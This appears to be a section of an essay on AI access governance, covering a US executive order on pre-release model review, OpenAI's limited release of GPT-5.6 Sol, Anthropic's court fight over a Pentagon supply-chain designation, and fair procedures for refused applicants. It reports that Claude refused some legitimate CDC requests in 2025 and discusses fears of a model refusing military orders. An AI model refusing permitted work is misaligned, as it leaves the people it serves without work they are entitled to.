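Safety research can also be harmful. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does safety research and, as MERICS notes, also develops advanced models, so the same people may work on both. Methods that make a model refuse to help build a bomb can also be used for censorship, such as making it refuse to discuss a massacre.

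A project reviewer could ask whether even countries that distrust the partner would be safer if it became good at this work. The answer is yes for research on keeping a model from resisting shutdown, or on testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. It is probably no for cheaper training methods, or for a list of prompts that reliably get past safeguards. Researchers could share work that passes this test by default, even with a university they would refuse to work with on capability research. For example, an American developer could let a Chinese team test a hosted model for a few weeks and publish the results, without sharing the model's weights or training methods.

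## Who may decide, and what is owed to those refused

In the Leeds example, a university decides whom its researchers may work with. For a commercial model, the developer usually decides, though its government may overrule it, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The fifth premise of the case for choosing by recipient is that whoever refuses has standing, meaning the right to decide. A pharmacist who suspects a customer of planning a poisoning may refuse to serve him, but she has no right to order every other pharmacist to do the same. A government may have that right if the law grants it.

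### Three possible deciders

The main candidates are the developer, the developer's government, and a standard that companies or countries agree on together.

| Decider | What it knows | Whom it answers to | What it may gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, and customers' requests on its own servers | Shareholders, regulators and courts | Protection from competitors |
| Its government | Intelligence on foreign armies, spies and criminals | Its own voters, legislature and courts | Leverage over the developer and other countries |
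| Agreed standard | What its members and outside testers report | The companies or countries that set it up | Established members can keep newcomers out |

None of them is accountable to a hospital abroad. The hospital can buy from a rival, which puts a little pressure on the developer, and its government can complain to Washington.

A developer cannot investigate a research institute's military ties as well as an intelligence agency can. But governments rely on developers to explain the models. When American officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the company sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions, according to Quartz (2026).

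### OpenAI's first twenty customers

That review followed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, a developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners.

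The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company left off the list could not sue under it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

The framework was still unfinished on 26 June, when OpenAI released Sol to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for a limited release, and describes the partners as ones "whose participation has been shared with the government". The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), though OpenAI's wording could mean only that officials received a list. OpenAI did not name the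 partners.

OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to take part because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected to the government's role. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

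The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI began a general release on 9 July after the administration approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the review as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve.

The government had a reasonable case for testing Sol first. OpenAI conceded that its tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. Most customers waited only 13 days, so they probably lost little. But the government could have tested the model without picking the customers. Officials could have published a rule, such as limiting the preview to companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software, and let OpenAI apply it. Nothing public shows what officials knew about the 20 partners or anyone they turned down.

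The government may also have had a financial interest. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing whether the government would take a stake in the company. As a shareholder, the government would profit from the company's sales while influencing which customers OpenAI's competitors could serve.

OpenAI could have declined the government's request, but it had good reason to doubt how voluntary the arrangement was, because the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline two weeks earlier.

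### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the developer imposed conditions on a customer that was its own democratic government. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

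In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

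Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one written determination dated 3 March until 19 March. Government lawyers later took a much narrower position than Hegseth's, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

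Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date and decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was the designation reasonable? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's views? | Yes, unlawfully | No |
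| Could it act before hearing from Anthropic? | No, because it had shown no urgency | Yes, on urgent national security grounds |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In the San Francisco case, the government relied on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

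In April, the US appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation blacklisting Anthropic. It weighed one company's financial losses against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). The court upheld the designation in September, and Henderson dissented. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised a sobering possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

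The rulings concern different laws, so both could stand. The two courts may also have had different dangers in mind. Anthropic cannot switch off a model on the Pentagon's machines, but the model could still refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon can look for such refusals in advance, because it tests each model in the situations where it plans to use that model. Fear of refusals is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to label the seller a security risk.

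Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

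### May a company refuse its own government?

Many people think an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer filed an appeals court brief supporting the government.

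This is a strong argument against letting a company overrule military decisions, but Anthropic was refusing to take part in two kinds of work, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. Anthropic's position was therefore closer to the pharmacist's than to a veto. If no other company could have supplied a comparable model, its refusal would have been much closer to a veto, and the democratic argument would have been stronger.

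The dispute also shows the limits of relying on developers to restrain governments. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and many companies would give in to avoid such a loss. A developer also decides whom its conditions protect. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, although people in other countries have as much reason to object to it and cannot vote in elections for the government that might surveil them.

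### The case for a shared standard

Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI soon after the June directive, warned of three consequences when companies and governments decide who gets access case by case in the name of security. The first is fragmentation, since each developer invents its own access tiers and some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received. Even the EU's code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" that developers are asked to give outside evaluators.

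Hurel also warns of exclusion, which affects everyone outside the United States, and of capture, where governments can shape what a developer sells because each company negotiates alone without a common standard. For example, a company that the US government has just designated a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review. Companies may also want to cooperate, since trusted-partner status helps them win government contracts.

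She proposes shared, published rules on who gets access and why. She contrasts the American order's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the AI Office may demand information or evaluate a model. She concedes that standards bodies are slow, and would start with a common vocabulary and published criteria for what triggers a review.

A shared rule does not remove conflicts of interest, as Greece showed when it licensed a spyware export under EU rules. Large AI companies could also write a standard that suits them, such as one that requires expensive certifications.

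Dividing the work would probably be better than giving it all to one party. A standards body could set the criteria and hear appeals, while developers make the everyday decisions, since they can see what customers do. A government could share intelligence about particular applicants, but to order a refusal it would need a specific legal power, subject to court review. This would let a company point to a rule that its competitors also follow, though it would not stop a determined government.

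### Fairness to the people refused

Even someone with the standing to decide can treat people unfairly. One complaint is that refusing a whole country penalizes its people for their government's conduct. The argument is that nobody should bear a burden because of something they did not do and could not prevent. People in an autocracy cannot vote their rulers out, and losing access is a burden, so refusing them is unfair.

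A developer can reply that refusing people access is not a punishment. A health authority may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, because he might be infectious. Similarly, a developer may refuse an innocent engineer because the police might force her to hand over her account. This answers the charge of punishment well, but it commits the developer to treating people as a decent health authority would. A quarantine should end when the danger does, release anyone who can show that he is not infectious, and provide for the people it confines. The developer should likewise review its refusals, make exceptions for people who can show that the risk does not apply to them, and help those it turns away where it safely can.

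Poorer countries have the further complaint that the same refusal harms them more, because they have less money to build their own models and fewer security staff to manage without one. They may then depend on whoever will supply them. Hurel points out that Singapore, which is not poor, has built its national programme on the Chinese model Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

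One reply is that a company does not owe everyone its best product, and that open weights create less dependence than an account with an American company. Both points are fair, though a country that downloads a model may still need foreign chips and engineers to run it. The reply is least convincing for cyber defence, because attackers can use stronger models against a clinic whose own security staff cannot get them.

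A company can also gain commercially by refusing a competitor. If outsiders cannot see its reasons, they cannot tell whether it acted for security or profit. The usual reply is that a mixed motive does not make a refusal wrong. Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership, for example, cost it revenue as well as hindering competitors. But even if every refusal is justified, outsiders cannot know that unless a reviewer with no stake in the outcome can see the evidence.

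The last complaint is that the criteria are secret. An applicant can correct a mistake only if she knows the rule and the facts behind the decision, so secret criteria leave mistakes uncorrected. Governments reply that publishing a threshold would reveal what they know about a model and help hostile applicants disguise themselves. That justifies keeping test questions and intelligence sources secret, but not hiding which kinds of organisation can qualify.

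Secrecy can leave errors uncorrected, as it did with the Pentagon's memo. Lin found that Anthropic could readily have corrected the memo's main claim if anyone had asked. She held that, unless the matter is urgent, the government must notify an organisation before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing. An appeals court had applied the same requirement in August in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. However, Lin noted that some foreign actors have no such rights. A hospital abroad may therefore have to rely on whatever procedure the developer offers.

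### What a fair procedure would contain

Under a defensible procedure, the developer would publish its criteria in enough detail for applicants to predict the result. "National security" is too vague, but an applicant who reads "we refuse organisations that must hand over their account to an intelligence service on request" knows what to disprove. The developer would give each refused applicant a reason and an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. Every refusal would expire on a set date unless the developer renewed it. Before refusing outright, the developer would consider narrower measures, such as a limit on use or a ban on particular tasks.

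| Safeguard | GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers | Supply-chain designations of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for choosing customers | Two laws that define the risk |
| Reasons | None in public | A memo whose factual claims Anthropic learned of during the lawsuit |
| Appeal | None under the executive order | Reconsideration by the Pentagon, then the courts |
| Review date | None published, but general release came after 13 days | None; one designation made Anthropic permanently ineligible for defence contracts |
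| Narrower measure first | A limited release, not a ban | Not used, although the Pentagon could have simply changed supplier |

The Pentagon's designations had a stronger legal basis than the choice of Sol's customers, and they did far more damage. Good procedure matters most when a refusal is severe and long-lasting, so a developer should focus its effort on those cases. It cannot hold a hearing for each of a million account holders, but it can send an automatic explanation and have a person review appeals from hospitals, water companies and others that a refusal could seriously harm.

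In urgent cases, such as when a developer sees a customer attacking a power station, it should suspend the account at once and hear the customer's side afterwards. Courts similarly allow the government to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without hearing from the group first, because advance notice would give it time to move the money. If giving full reasons would expose an investigation, the independent reviewer could see the evidence while the applicant gets a summary.

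### A hospital in an unsupported country

Suppose a public hospital in a poor autocracy has three security staff, who want to use a restricted model to look for flaws in the software that stores patients' records. The developer does not serve their country, because the government there can compel anyone in the country to share access. Under a simple location rule, the developer rejects the application without considering its purpose. An American hospital could get official help, since Trump's executive order tells the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

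Under the fairer procedure, the developer would tell the hospital that the problem is compulsion, so the staff could respond. They could name the three users, allow the developer to store and review their requests, and accept access that lets them scan one system but not build attack tools. These measures would not stop the police from taking over the account, but they would limit what the police could do before the developer closed it.

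The developer could also help the hospital without opening an account for it, by asking an approved security firm in another country to examine the software and send the hospital only the findings. Anthropic already lets some security firms work for clients in a similar way. The findings could still be dangerous, because other hospitals may use the same software and the government's hackers could exploit a flaw there. The firm should therefore tell the software's maker first, and give the hospital a fix or temporary protection before sharing the technical details.

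Suppose there is a 5% chance that the government would misuse a full account, that going without help would cost the hospital $200,000, and that evasion and substitution are the same as in the earlier examples. Under the decision rule, refusing the account is then worthwhile only if misuse would do more than about $15 million of damage. A hostile intelligence service could easily do that with a strong model, so refusal may well be right. If providing help through the security firm instead cuts the chance of misuse to 0.5%, the threshold rises to about $159 million, and the case for refusing that help is much weaker. The figures are invented, but a developer that considers only the full account will not make the second comparison.

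If the country's intelligence service runs the hospital's network, the developer might reasonably refuse to share even the findings. It should still tell the hospital why, allow an appeal, and review the case in six months or when open models are equally capable. Meanwhile, the software's maker could send the fixes to every hospital without needing to know who runs their networks.
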